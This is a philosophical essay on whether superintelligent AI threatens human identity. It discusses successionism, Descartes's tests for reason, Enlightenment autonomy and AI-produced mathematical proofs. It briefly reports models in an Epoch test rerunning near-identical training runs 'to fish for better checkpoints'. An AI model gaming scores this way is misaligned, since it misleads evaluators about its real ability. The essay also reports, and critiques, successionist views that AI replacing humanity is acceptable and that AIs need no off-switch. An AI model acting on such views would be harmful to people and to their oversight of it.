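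Agar has another worry, which applies even if the mind survives. He objects to radical enhancement, which would raise our abilities far beyond what is now possible for humans, but has no general objection to modest improvements. Many of the things we value suit creatures with roughly our abilities. Someone whose intelligence had increased a thousandfold might find her old friends as dull as we would find a conversation with a toddler, and the novel she spent ten years writing might seem trivial to her. She might be happy about this, but Agar denies that her later happiness gives her a good reason to change, because it would depend on values she doesn't hold now.

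A transhumanist can reply that growing up works the same way. A six-year-old may be horrified to hear that he will lose interest in his toy trains, but he would be making a mistake if he refused to grow up. Agar therefore needs to explain why radical enhancement is worse than ordinary maturing. One difference is that adults usually still care about much of what they cared about as children, including their families, and they live among others who have changed in the same way. Nobody knows how much a radically enhanced person would keep. On Parfit's view, too, a change that left very little would lose much of what matters in survival, even if there were no moment at which anyone died.

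### The people who want a successor

Moravec expected machines to inherit the future and welcomed the prospect, calling them our "mind children." Successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity as its heir, now has a following in the AI industry.

In September 2025, the market researcher Dan Faggella held an invitation-only symposium in New York on creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. Attendees included staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, as well as the journalist Sigal Samuel, who wrote about the event in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella argued that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity is a torch carrying its flame. He suggested that if AI could carry the flame much further, we should let it.

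The guests wanted different things. A biologist hoped to merge humans with AI and expected only a select group to make it through. A researcher from a major AI company said it would be fine if no humans survived, because AI has learned from human text and the human spirit would live on in it. The former congressman Brad Carson told the room that he wanted AI to remain a tool, and Faggella called him brave for coming.

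Richard Sutton, an AI researcher who won the Turing Award in 2025, compares AIs to children. In an article excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asks whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, he said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA".

Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of these movements, thinks the word "successionism" is misleading. Many people in Silicon Valley reject replacement by separate machines but still want posthumans to displace our species, according to *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026). They want the posthumans to be transformed versions of *us*. An earlier essay, *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025), gives the example of the investor Peter Thiel. When an interviewer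 asked whether the human race should survive, Thiel hesitated before saying yes, and then said he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies.

Torres is right that both plans could end with no *Homo sapiens*. But if the psychological approach is correct, the plans could differ enormously for the people involved, because a person might survive being transformed but not being replaced. The difference matters much less to people who can't afford the transformation or don't want it.

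Public statements don't always make clear which plan the speaker has in mind. In October 2026, Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software. Musk did not mention what should happen to humans afterwards. The AI researcher Gary Marcus took the post to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines, and Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many others did too.

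*The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an October 2025 blog post, suggests that such ideas spread because thinking about the risks of AI is painful, and people can relieve the pain by seeing replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. This may well be true of some successionists. But a comforting belief can still be correct, so we need to look at the reasons they give.

### What would make a machine our heir

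Sutton's comparison and Moravec's phrase both suggest that machines would be our heirs because they came from us. Machines do descend from us in a sense, since people design them and train them on human writing, but this is too weak a test for an heir. A machine whose only goal was to make paper clips would come from us as much as any other AI if people built it and trained it on every book ever written. We also don't think that children may kill their parents. Sutton is right that parents wouldn't want an off switch for a child, but parents do try to raise children who won't murder them, and every society has laws to deal with those who do.

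Perhaps an heir has to resemble us. The most similar successors would be uploads with our memories and characters, followed by conscious machines with feelings like ours. But similarity isn't enough either. Creatures in another galaxy could be exactly like us and have inherited nothing from us, like Hull's tigers on another planet.

A better idea is that heirs carry on what we care about. An AI that had learned from us to value knowledge, kindness and music would have a much stronger claim to be our heir than the paper-clip machine. According to Samuel in Vox, successionists think it is wrong even to align AIs with human values, because AIs could become our moral superiors. But we can only judge a future AI superior by our own standards. Faggella himself imagines AIs that are conscious and full of bliss, and humans already value both. If we could not understand the machines' values, we would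 have no grounds for calling the machines worthy.

An AI might also count as our heir if we endorsed it, just as people choose their heirs by making a will. But no one can make a will for everyone else, so a small group can't leave the world to a machine while most people object. A will also takes effect only after death, and having an excellent heir doesn't give anyone a reason to die sooner.

The philosopher James Lenman (2002) argues in *On becoming extinct* that, from an impersonal point of view, it doesn't matter when humanity disappears. But it is reasonable, he argues, for people to want successors who will think about them and their work after they are gone, much as people want to have children. If an heir is meant to satisfy this wish, a machine that remembered us and took up our unfinished projects might be something like an heir, but simply having better experiences than ours would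 not make it one.

### Is it prejudice to prefer humans?

Successionists often accuse their critics of speciesism, a bias in favour of one's own species that they compare to racism. Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly accused Musk of it in 2015, when Musk objected to letting digital minds take over. Faggella similarly complained at the symposium about questions that would "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes".

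The charge of species bias is partly fair. If a machine could suffer, it would be wrong to ignore its suffering just because it wasn't human. But that doesn't justify replacing humans. If a happier family could live in your home, it wouldn't follow that they may kill you and move in, and nobody would call you prejudiced for objecting. To justify replacement, successionists must also assume that only the total amount of value matters, regardless of who has it. That assumption would also support replacing humans with happier *humans*, so it has nothing to do with species bias.

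Samuel attacks the idea behind this premise, writing in Vox that no one hands out value from a cosmic vantage point, that "it's always value to someone", and that we are valuable to us. This is a good reply to Faggella's picture of humanity as a torch. Unlike a torch, people have lives that matter to them, so they have reason to mind being thrown away after lighting another.

The reply is not sufficient on its own, though. If future AIs were conscious, their lives would be valuable to them too, so a successionist can agree that value is always value to someone and still want more and happier beings to exist. Any group, including a ruling class that wants to keep its servants, can also claim that it is valuable to itself.

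Unlike the successor Faggella imagines, we already exist. People alive today have plans and families, and killing them would wrong them. We don't wrong an unbuilt machine by deciding not to build it. This reply doesn't depend on humans being better than machines or on the human body being special. It would lose much of its force once conscious machines existed, because they would have lives of their own to lose. That would give us a reason to find fair terms for living together, but no reason to disappear.

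## Identity as having a trait nothing else has

Even if people and conscious machines found fair terms for living together, humans would no longer be the only beings on Earth who can reason. Distinctiveness, the third candidate for F, means having a trait that no other kind of being has. Philosophers have often looked for such a trait to explain what a human being is.

### The rational animal

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle asked what activity is characteristic of human beings. He ruled out everything they share with other living things, such as feeding and growth, which plants share, and perception, which horses and oxen share. That left activity guided by reason. Building on this idea, later philosophers defined humans as "rational animals", where "animal" is the larger class and "rational" distinguishes humans within it.

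But Aristotle did not think that a trait was essential just because it was unique. In the *Topics*, he gave the ability to learn grammar as an example of a trait that only humans have but that isn't what makes them human. He also believed in gods with intellects far better than ours. In the third century, the philosopher Porphyry excluded the gods by defining a human being as a rational *mortal* animal. Medieval Christians believed in angels who were much cleverer than people, and they still defined humans as rational animals. So the classical definition never required humans to be the only reasoners, or the best ones. A superintelligent machine wouldn't meet the definition either, because it wouldn't be an animal.

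### Descartes's two tests

In *Discourse on the method* (1637), Descartes compared humans with machines as well as with animals. He regarded living bodies as machines made by God, and he thought that nobody could tell a mechanical ape with the right organs from a real one. But he thought people could tell a mechanical human from a real one in two ways.

First, Descartes thought a machine couldn't hold a conversation. He could imagine one that asked what you wanted when you touched it in one place and cried out in pain when you touched it in another, but not one that arranged words in new ways to answer whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can. Magpies and parrots can utter words but can't do this either, whereas people born deaf and mute invent signs to express their thoughts.

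Second, the machine would fail at some tasks, however good it was at others. Descartes held that reason is a "universal instrument" that people can use in any situation, while a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action. He thought it practically impossible for a machine to have enough different parts to cope with "all the occurrences of life".

On this view, outperforming humans at one task is not evidence of reason. A clock made of wheels and weights keeps time better than any person. Descartes argued that if animals owed their special skills to reason, they would have more of it than we do and would surpass us at everything. Since they do most things badly, he took their skills as evidence that they have no reason at all.

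### Applying the tests in late 2026

Today's language models easily pass the first test because they can give a fitting reply to almost anything. Critics answer that the models don't understand their own words. The linguist Emily Bender called them "stochastic parrots" in a paper, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted in response that he was one too, "and so r u", as an essay in Aeon recounts. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) used the phrase as a joke in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. But Descartes's complaint about parrots was that they could not reply fittingly. Anyone who accepts that a chatbot can reply fittingly but denies that it understands has given up Descartes's test, which treated fitting replies as the sign of understanding.

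The second test is harder to score. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, implies that a simple estimate of the number of primes up to any number *n* is off by not much more than the square root of *n*. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. It is about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof the next day, after several independent checkers had accepted it.

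Another model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, set a record on the mathematics benchmarks that the research group Epoch AI tracks, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

Descartes could still say that all this is mechanical, like the working of a clock, so we also need to look at where models fail. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time for experiments. After an adjustment for speed, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Claude Fable 5's method didn't help at all. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, which Fable 5 described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".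 Two newer models didn't fully match the human method either, even though they had probably seen it in their training data.

Models fall short at office work too. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded them on tasks Epoch's staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best two scored 65% on average. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that even these newer models didn't meet the standard Epoch sets for employees. Ability is also uneven within technical work. Despite its record in mathematics, Astra was behind Fable 5.1 at software engineering, according to Lee. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a pattern in which agents make progress on tasks where success is easy to verify but struggle with research where it isn't.

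Even the Riemann proof was not the work of a machine alone. Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that current AI could not have found it without months of guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician. This is a good reason to think that humans have not yet lost their place in mathematics, but a much weaker reason to deny that the machine reasoned, since doctoral students also need guidance.

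These failures seem unlike a clock's, because a clock can only keep time, while the same models can write proofs, produce graphics and plan research, though often not well enough to meet Epoch's standards. Most people couldn't invent a training method either, and nobody concludes that they lack reason. Descartes was asking about what ordinary people do every day. Making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen is closer to what he had in mind, and the Aeon essay uses it as an example of something a robot arm programmed with explicit rules can't do.

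A superintelligence would pass the second test almost by definition, at least for intellectual tasks, because it would outperform humans in virtually all domains. By Descartes's argument, a being that surpassed us at everything would have more reason than we do. He would have had to give up either that argument or his belief that reason can't arise from matter.

### Earlier displacements

Long before computers existed, people were predicting that humanity would lose its first place. In 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the English writer Samuel Butler wrote to a New Zealand newspaper that humans were creating their own successors. He predicted that machines would eventually keep humans much as humans keep horses and dogs. Taylor and Dorin note in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018) that he expected humans to be well treated and probably better off.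 In 1865, he described machines as extensions of the human body instead of a competing species.

Sigmund Freud gave the best-known history of such losses in 1917, when he described three blows to humanity's self-love. Copernicus showed that the Earth is not the centre of the universe, Darwin showed that humans descend from animals, and Freud's own psychoanalysis showed that the conscious self does not control the mind.

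In 1967, the historian Bruce Mazlish added a fourth step. He thought that each of the first three had removed a supposed gap, such as the one between humans and animals, and that the gap between humans and machines would be next. He believed that people had to accept this to live well with the machines they made. The philosopher Luciano Floridi describes a different fourth revolution, which he credits to Alan Turing. He argues that computers have ended the human monopoly on tasks that used to require thought, although he denies that computers understand anything.

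In his 1950 paper on whether machines can think, Turing described a "heads in the sand" objection: the consequences of thinking machines would be so dreadful that we should hope they are impossible. He suspected that it appealed most to intellectuals, because they value thinking most and base their belief in human superiority on it. He didn't think the objection needed refuting and wrote that "consolation would be more appropriate".

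Turing was right that dread is not evidence about what machines can do. But someone who fears for human identity can accept that machines will think and still ask what will happen to people when they do, and Turing's joke about consolation doesn't address that question.

The earlier displacements seem to have changed how people saw themselves without ending human identity. A Victorian who came to believe she descended from apes still had the same family and work, and many people kept their religion by reading Genesis less literally. Freud may also have exaggerated the first blow. The scholar Dennis Danielson points out that many medieval writers considered the centre of the universe its lowest and dirtiest part, so moving the Earth away from it was hardly a demotion.

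People may not adjust to superintelligence as well as they did to the discoveries of Copernicus and Darwin. Those discoveries corrected mistakes, since the Earth had never been at the centre and humans had always descended from other animals. But humans really have been the best reasoners on Earth, as far as anyone knows, and superintelligence would end that. After the earlier discoveries, people could still take comfort in their intelligence, for example in being the only apes clever enough to discover evolution. They would lose that comfort too if machines became more intelligent than them.

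### How humans could lose uniqueness without changing

To say that humans are distinctive in having some trait is to make two claims:

(a) Humans have the trait.

(b) Nothing else has it.

Only claim (a) is about what humans are like. Claim (b) is about everything else in the universe, so it can become false without any change in humans. The philosopher Peter Geach called this kind of change a "Cambridge change". In his example, which comes from Plato, Socrates becomes shorter than the boy Theaetetus because Theaetetus grows.

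If F is being the only reasoner, a single reasoning machine would be enough to make premise (2) of the argument about identity true. But premise (1) becomes very hard to believe. Suppose that a species in the Andromeda galaxy learned to reason a million years ago. Then humans have never been the only reasoners, and if their identity consists in being the only ones, they have never had it. Few people would accept that discovering a species in Andromeda could show that humans never had their identity.

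Defining identity by distinctiveness also leads to strange results in the four scenarios. In coexistence, humans lose their distinctiveness completely even though nothing about them has changed, and they lose no more of it in dependence. In merger, if all the intelligent machinery ended up inside people, humans would still be the only reasoners on Earth, even though they had changed almost beyond recognition. In replacement, no humans are left. A theory of human identity should not treat coexistence as a greater loss than a merger that transforms everyone.

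A trait can be essential to who someone is without being unique to her. A defender might disagree, on the grounds that a trait shared with other things couldn't make a thing what it is. But consider an old woman who is the last living speaker of her language. She learned it from her mother, and she prays and counts in it, so speaking it is central to who she is. If another speaker were found, it would still be just as central, even though she would no longer be the only one who speaks it.

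A trait can be essential to someone even if other people share it, and a trait that only she has can be inessential. If she were the only person in her village with a freckle on her left ear, she could lose the freckle without losing anything that mattered to her.

A definition of a *kind* does have to separate it from other kinds, as the objection says, but a combination of traits can do this even if each trait also occurs elsewhere. For example, in Porphyry's scheme gods are rational and horses are mortal, but only humans are both.

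Suppose instead that the newcomer speaks much better than the old woman, remembers hundreds of songs she has forgotten, and corrects her grammar. The linguists who used to visit her now visit him. She still speaks her language, but she is no longer the authority on it, and she may be lonely and hurt. This is much closer to what superintelligence would do to people proud of their intellects. Her loss is real, but it comes from how others now treat her, and they could keep visiting her.

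### Moving the line

When a machine acquires a trait thought to be uniquely human, people often say that some other trait is what really makes us human. Turing noticed this habit in 1950. His critics granted that machines could do many things, then named one they would never do, such as fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream. Psychologists have since studied the habit in experiments.

A machine's success can show that a trait was less important than people thought, so changing one's mind about which traits matter isn't always an evasion. The change is principled if there were good reasons to care about the new trait before machines acquired the old one, and if people also apply the new standard to humans.

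The Riemann proof has already prompted a move of this kind. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should be something mathematicians can grasp and share. They write that a proof is special because anyone can, in principle, go through it and see that the result is true without trusting someone else. A human reader can't do that with the Riemann proof's seventeen million lines of code.

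They have a good case that the standard is older than the new proof and not an excuse invented in response to it. Mathematicians made similar complaints in 1976, when a computer checked the many cases in the proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1994, the mathematician William Thurston wrote that mathematicians aim to advance human understanding of mathematics. Aaronson, who is much more excited about the new proof, also expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can reconstruct its ideas for themselves.

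However, this doesn't show that machines can't meet the standard. Human experts have already unpacked an earlier AI proof of a weaker result, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a draft of a readable guide to the new proof, which the mathematician is writing with the help of three AI systems. The 265-page draft is far from finished and still relies on thirteen unproved hypotheses. If it succeeds, machines will have helped to produce the understanding as well as the proof. De Toffoli and Duede could still say that mathematics is *for* human understanding, which seems right, but that claim is about the purpose of mathematics and doesn't identify an ability that humans have and machines lack.

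Creativity is a less secure way to distinguish humans from machines. The Aeon essay contrasts searching through existing options with rethinking what is possible, as Einstein did when he replaced Newton's ideas of space and time. Epoch's test is some evidence that the models it tried were poor at producing new ideas. But hardly any human has done what Einstein did, so defining humans by that level of creativity would exclude almost everyone. If a lower level is enough, machines may already have reached it.

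There are much better reasons to care about feeling. People cared about pain and love long before there were computers, and nearly every human can feel both. But as the Aeon essay points out, tests of behaviour can't settle whether a machine feels anything. A person who draws the line at feeling may therefore never have to admit that a machine has crossed it, whether or not the line is correct.

The case for embodiment is similar. Shah (2026), in *The Divine Human*, attacks a newspaper column that called AI brains "greater" than human ones. She replies that a brain is part of a body, which lets it recognise the smell of rain on dry earth, coordinate hundreds of muscles and form bonds with others. This is a good objection to comparing a person with a problem-solving program. But dogs can smell rain and form bonds too, and Shah herself wants to show how much humans have in common with other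 animals. Defining ourselves by embodiment and feeling may separate us from machines, but it gives up much of what was supposed to separate us from animals. To differ from both, we would have to combine reason with an animal body, which returns us to the definition of humans as rational animals.

### Whether "superhuman" is the right word

In an essay in Noema, Shannon Vallor criticizes the comparison itself. At a conference in 2023, she asked the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman just by solving problems faster. "Aren't *we* more than that?" she asked. She thinks the word "superhuman" makes sense only if we have already reduced a human being to someone who performs tasks, so talk of superhuman AI devalues people before any such machine exists.

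The best reply is that "superhuman" can describe performance at a task without implying anything about a person's other qualities. We can call a crane's strength superhuman without implying that humans are only good for lifting. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence likewise compares only cognitive performance. Bengio's warnings about losing control don't depend on a broader comparison either, because a machine that could outplan everyone might be dangerous whether or not it had any empathy.

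This reply defends careful uses of the word, but Vallor can answer that intelligence is different from lifting because no one ever defined humans by their strength. People have been told for centuries that reason raises them above other animals, so if they hear that a machine has superhuman intelligence, they may well conclude that it is a better version of what they are. They would be responsible for that mistake, but the tradition of defining humans by their reason would have made it easy to make.

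In her 2024 essay, Vallor claims that the most ordinary human does "vastly more" than the most powerful AI. That is harder to defend now if she is counting tasks, but her main point doesn't depend on it. If being human never meant outperforming everything else, a machine that outperforms us doesn't make us less human.

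## The Enlightenment self, and why machines that reason disturb it

Many people think that judging for oneself is part of being human, though outperforming everyone else never was. In the Enlightenment's picture, a person is a separate individual who uses their own reason to decide what to believe and how to live. If F is this self-governing reason, it looks much safer than uniqueness, because a person can keep judging for herself whatever machines do. Yet some of the gloomiest writing about AI comes from people who care about the Enlightenment.

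The philosopher Charles Taylor's *Sources of the Self* (1989) is a history of this picture. In *Précis of Sources of the Self*, Taylor (1994) uses "modern identity" to mean our present understanding of what it is to be an agent, a person or a self, and adds that such understandings vary over history. So machines might disturb a way of seeing ourselves that is only a few centuries old, and earlier people were fully human without it.

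### Descartes, Locke and Kant

In the *Discourse*, Descartes resolved to accept as true only what he clearly knew to be true. He then tried to doubt everything he could. His senses had sometimes deceived him, and in dreams he had believed in things that weren't there. He could even pretend that he had no body. But he couldn't pretend that he didn't exist, because someone had to be doing the pretending. He concluded that he was a thing whose whole nature is to think, and which could exist without a body.

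The last step needs more support than Descartes gave it. Antoine Arnauld, one of his first critics, pointed out that someone can be certain a triangle has a right angle while doubting Pythagoras's theorem, even though the theorem is true of every such triangle. In the same way, Descartes could be certain of his mind and doubt his body even if his mind couldn't exist without it. Despite this flaw in the argument, many people who don't believe in souls still think of themselves as minds that happen to have bodies.

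Taylor finds a more practical version of this self in Locke, who had separated the person from the living human body. Locke denied that people naturally tend towards the truth, so he thought they had to clear away the errors that custom and schooling had taught them. They can do this because they can stand back from their habits and desires and treat them as things to change. Giannini, in *Student Reflections*, quotes Taylor, who calls someone who takes this "radical stance of disengagement" in order to remake himself the "punctual self". For example, a man who fears dogs might decide that the fear comes from childhood stories and train himself out of it.

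"Punctual" here means like a point. If the man can stand back from his fear of dogs, his religion and his taste in music, none of them seems to be what he really is. Only his power to stand back remains, and it has no more size than a point in geometry. *Being Modern*, First Things' review of Taylor's book, calls this self "extensionless".

Kant was more interested in how people bind themselves than in how they remake themselves. In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, he wrote that everything in nature works according to laws, but only rational beings can act on their *idea* of a law. A stone falls without any idea of gravity, while a woman may return a lost wallet because she thinks people ought to return what isn't theirs. Kant called this autonomy, or giving the moral law to oneself, and he thought it gave every person dignity.

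Descartes, Locke and Kant all describe a person who can step back from upbringing, authority and impulse and decide for himself. In a passage that Giannini quotes, Taylor notes that Descartes and Locke both tell us to think for ourselves. Both also hold that knowledge isn't genuine until you develop it yourself. Kant later made the courage to use one's own understanding the motto of the Enlightenment.

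Descartes, Locke and Kant disagree about what reason is for. Descartes wanted certainty, Locke wanted people to control their own habits, and Kant thought reason's highest task was to produce a good will. They also disagree about where moral rules come from. On Taylor's reading, Locke thought people should remake themselves to fit God's law, and that following that law is the highest moral course because God can attach rewards and punishments to it. Kant thought someone who obeys a rule only for a reward isn't acting morally.

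### Whether a better reasoner is more of a person

If reasoning is the core of a person, something that reasons better can seem to be more of what we are than we are ourselves. Set out in steps, the thought is:

(1) What makes someone a person is, at bottom, that he or she reasons.

(2) The better something reasons, the more fully it is a person.

(3) Superintelligent machines would reason better than humans.

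(4) So superintelligent machines would be more fully persons than humans are.

Premise (1) doesn't fit even Descartes's view. He defined a thinking thing as one that doubts, understands, wills, imagines and feels. Someone daydreaming is thinking in this sense, but not reasoning.

Taylor himself considers the punctual self an inadequate basis for understanding moral agency, Bull reports in *Slavery and the Multiple Self*, because people's moral reactions depend on what they think human beings are and why they matter. Taylor also describes another modern tradition, which runs from Montaigne to the Romantics and values self-exploration over self-control. Its later form is the idea that each person has their own way of being human and must be true to it. A widower who rereads his wife's letters, for example, may be working out who he is without her. Being able to read the letters much faster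 wouldn't make a machine better at being him.

*Personhood as strongly valued*, a study of Taylor's view, goes further and argues that machines "do not have a world", meaning a space of things that concern them, and so could become persons only by first becoming living beings. Current machines may well lack such a world, but we would need a further argument to show that only living things can have concerns.

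The literary scholar Thomas Pfau (2024) also objects to reducing people to reasoners. *Grandeur et Misère de l'Homme* argues that people can stand back from their thoughts and consider what those thoughts are worth, while Descartes's thinking thing only processes them. Pfau is right that this ability matters, but it is an odd thing to cite against the Enlightenment, since Taylor found the same ability in Locke.

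Descartes would also have doubted premise (2). He said at the start of the *Discourse* that reason is complete in each human being, and that people differ only in lesser respects, such as how quickly they think. A slow student is therefore as much a human being as Newton. But this principle applies only to members of the same species, so it leaves open whether another kind of being could have more reason than any of us.

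A better objection to premise (2) is that being a person may only require passing a threshold. A woman of ninety isn't more of an adult than a woman of thirty, although she has lived three times as long. Similarly, anyone who can reason well enough to understand and keep a promise might be fully a person, and extra intelligence might make her better at chess without making her more of a person.

Premise (3) is close to true by definition, but the definition of superintelligence doesn't require an inner life. Descartes was certain that he existed because he was aware of his own thinking, and a machine might give better answers than anyone without having that awareness.

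Even if all the premises were true, humans would still be persons. A kind man doesn't become less kind when he meets a saint.

The Enlightenment's own standards lead to a more serious problem. A reasonable person trusts a source that is much more reliable than she is, but if she accepts its answers without being able to follow its reasons, she isn't thinking for herself. A superintelligence would be more reliable than anyone on almost every question, and its reasons might often be too long or too strange to follow. In those cases, she would have to choose between being reasonable and thinking for herself.

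People have lived with a milder form of this conflict for centuries. A patient trusts her cardiologist without understanding the heart. But she uses her own judgement in choosing whom to trust, and the cardiologist could explain the treatment if she had the time and patience to learn. The conflict is much sharper if nobody can explain the answer.

### Kissinger on answers without explanations

This was one of Kissinger's main worries in *How the Enlightenment Ends*, published in The Atlantic in 2018. At a conference, he had heard a speaker describe a program that would soon challenge the best players of Go, a board game more complex than chess. The program had learned by playing against itself. Kissinger began to wonder whether humans might end up like the Incas, facing a culture they could not understand.

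In his account, the printing press allowed the Age of Reason to replace the Age of Religion, because individual insight took over from faith. He thought the internet was already undermining this achievement, because people retrieve information without thinking about what it means and "human cognition loses its personal character". He expected AI to make some of these problems worse.

Kissinger had three main concerns about AI itself. It might misinterpret instructions, change how people think and what they value, or reach its goals without being able to explain how. He imagined a driverless car forced to choose between killing a grandparent and killing a child. If someone asked the car for its reasons, an honest answer might be that it doesn't know, or that we wouldn't understand. He wrote that every civilisation has had some way of explaining the world, such as religion in the Middle Ages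 and reason in the Enlightenment. He asked what would become of human consciousness if AI surpassed people's power to explain the world.

In 2018, Kissinger thought that machines were only memorising and computing on an unprecedented scale, not thinking. He feared that people would mistake this for thought and either imitate it or simply accept the results, and so lose "the capacity that has been the essence of human cognition". In a later article, he, Schmidt and Huttenlocher asked instead what we are if AI thinks.

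An answer without an explanation need not have this effect. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and the mystery gave scientists something to investigate. Kissinger himself asked whether people could learn the Go program's moves now that they had seen them. Chess gives some reason for optimism, since masters still play, and some say they have learned from AlphaZero's successors.

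Kissinger's example of a machine that can't explain itself is also dated, because today's language models can generate an explanation of almost anything on request. But a fluent explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer, and a person who accepts the explanation without checking it is no more independent than one who accepts the answer. Kissinger's fear still applies to those who stop checking, and people have more reason to stop as the machines get better.

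### Proofs that nobody has read

Mathematics is a good test of this fear, because mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true as well as whether it is. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that about ten thousand AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the agents proved that a flow that starts smooth, under a smooth force, can break down in finite time. Their proof is 166 pages long, and the version that Lean checked has 616,000 lines.

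Gamburd (2026), a mathematician, asks what this does to the Enlightenment in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, which he finished twelve days later. As far as he knew, no human had yet read the whole proof. He argues that mathematics had been the Enlightenment's "existence proof". An existence proof shows that at least one thing of a certain kind exists, for instance by producing an example. The Enlightenment wanted knowledge that anybody could check and that didn't depend on authority, and geometry was already an example of it.

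He illustrates this with a story about Thomas Hobbes. At forty, Hobbes found a copy of Euclid open at Pythagoras's theorem in a gentleman's library. He swore that the theorem was impossible. Then he read the proof, which sent him back to an earlier proposition, and that one to another, until he was convinced without having to take anybody's word for it.

Gamburd distinguishes a demonstration, which shows someone why a statement is true, from a certificate, which only makes it certain. He argues that for about three centuries, apart from a few disputed cases, mathematicians could be certain of a statement only if they had a demonstration of it. Computers had already helped to prove famous theorems, but humans had devised the strategy. Even in August 2026, when two mathematicians used AI to prove a related result about fluids, one of them could explain the main ideas to the mathematician Terence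 Tao in a half-hour phone call.

Gamburd presumes people can still read OpenAI's proof. He worries more about future proofs so tangled that no one could understand them in a lifetime. Training that rewards a machine only for proofs that pass a proof checker does not favor readable ones. He calls a statement "revealed" if it is certainly true and the people who hold it can't understand it but accept it on the authority of whatever certified it. Medieval articles of faith were like this, and the Enlightenment tried to get rid of them.

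Gamburd admits that mathematicians already rely on many results they haven't checked. He compares this trust to holding a promissory note, which anyone with the right training could redeem by reading the proof. No one could do that with an unreadable proof. If mathematicians accept such proofs anyway, he writes, "there is no ground left on which autonomous reason can stand".

That goes too far, because an existence proof remains valid when people find things of another kind. If a zoologist shows that black swans exist by catching one, a thousand white swans won't prove her wrong. Anyone can still follow Pythagoras's theorem back to its starting points, as Hobbes did, so we still have an example of knowledge that doesn't rest on authority. Unreadable proofs would instead end the assurance that whenever humanity knows a theorem, some human understands it.

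The comparison with religious authority is also only partly fair. Gamburd says that the authority behind a revealed theorem would be Lean and the company that owns the AI. But OpenAI has published its Lean code, so anyone with enough computing power can rerun the check without trusting the company, whereas a medieval peasant had no way to repeat a miracle. People who rerun the check use their own judgement about whether the theorem is true, though they still don't learn why it is true.

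Some mathematicians think the problem will pass. Timothy Gowers, whose view Gamburd reports, says that the machines' proofs are badly written but not unreadable, and that the bad writing is almost certainly temporary. M. Levent Doğan asks why an AI that is extremely good at proving theorems should be incapable of explaining them. The evidence is mixed. In the first paper about OpenAI's construction, three mathematicians wrote that they had used Claude and ChatGPT mostly for "deciphering" its statements, so they needed help to read the proof, but machines could provide it.

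Gamburd replies that he doesn't assume it will be. He only wants mathematicians to wait for the explanation before they count a result as mathematics. He thinks the decision is still theirs, because journals, referees and prize committees can withhold acceptance until a human understands the proof and can explain to others why it works. Two months later, the Riemann proof made the choice harder. It is far longer, but few mathematicians would want to pretend they don't know the answer.

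Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, whom Gamburd quotes, however, welcomes useful mathematical truths even if we can't understand them. He is right if all we want from mathematics is true statements. But Hobbes fell in love with geometry because he had seen for himself why the theorem was true, and being told that it was true could not have given him that understanding.

### Kant's reply

So far, the danger has been to humans as *knowers*. A follower of Kant can answer that human dignity never depended on knowing more than anyone else. Kant begins the main argument of *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* with the claim that only a good will is good without limitation. Intelligence, wit and judgement are usually worth having, but they can become "extremely evil and harmful" in someone whose will is bad. A villain's cool head makes him both more dangerous and more abominable. By the same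 reasoning, brilliance in planning a murder would not make a superintelligence any better.

This kind of worth doesn't depend on success either. Kant writes that a good will that tried its hardest and achieved nothing would still shine like a jewel. Later in the book he says that something has a price if an equivalent can replace it, and dignity if nothing can. Skill at work has a market price. If a translator loses her job to a program, the price of her skill falls, but she keeps her dignity, because it rests on her ability to give herself the moral law.

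Suppose, for example, that she needs money and is thinking of borrowing it by promising to repay it, though she knows she can't. Kant asks her to state the principle she would be acting on and then to ask whether she could will that everyone act on it. If everyone made false promises when short of money, nobody would believe such promises, and hers wouldn't get her the loan. So she can't will the principle as a law for everyone, and she must not act on it. She has worked this out with her own reason, without anyone having to threaten her.

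This doesn't take great intelligence. Kant thought that even the most ordinary understanding could easily reach a high degree of correctness in moral matters, whereas pure reason goes badly wrong when it speculates about the world. If he was right, a superintelligence would have much less to teach us about our basic duties than about physics.
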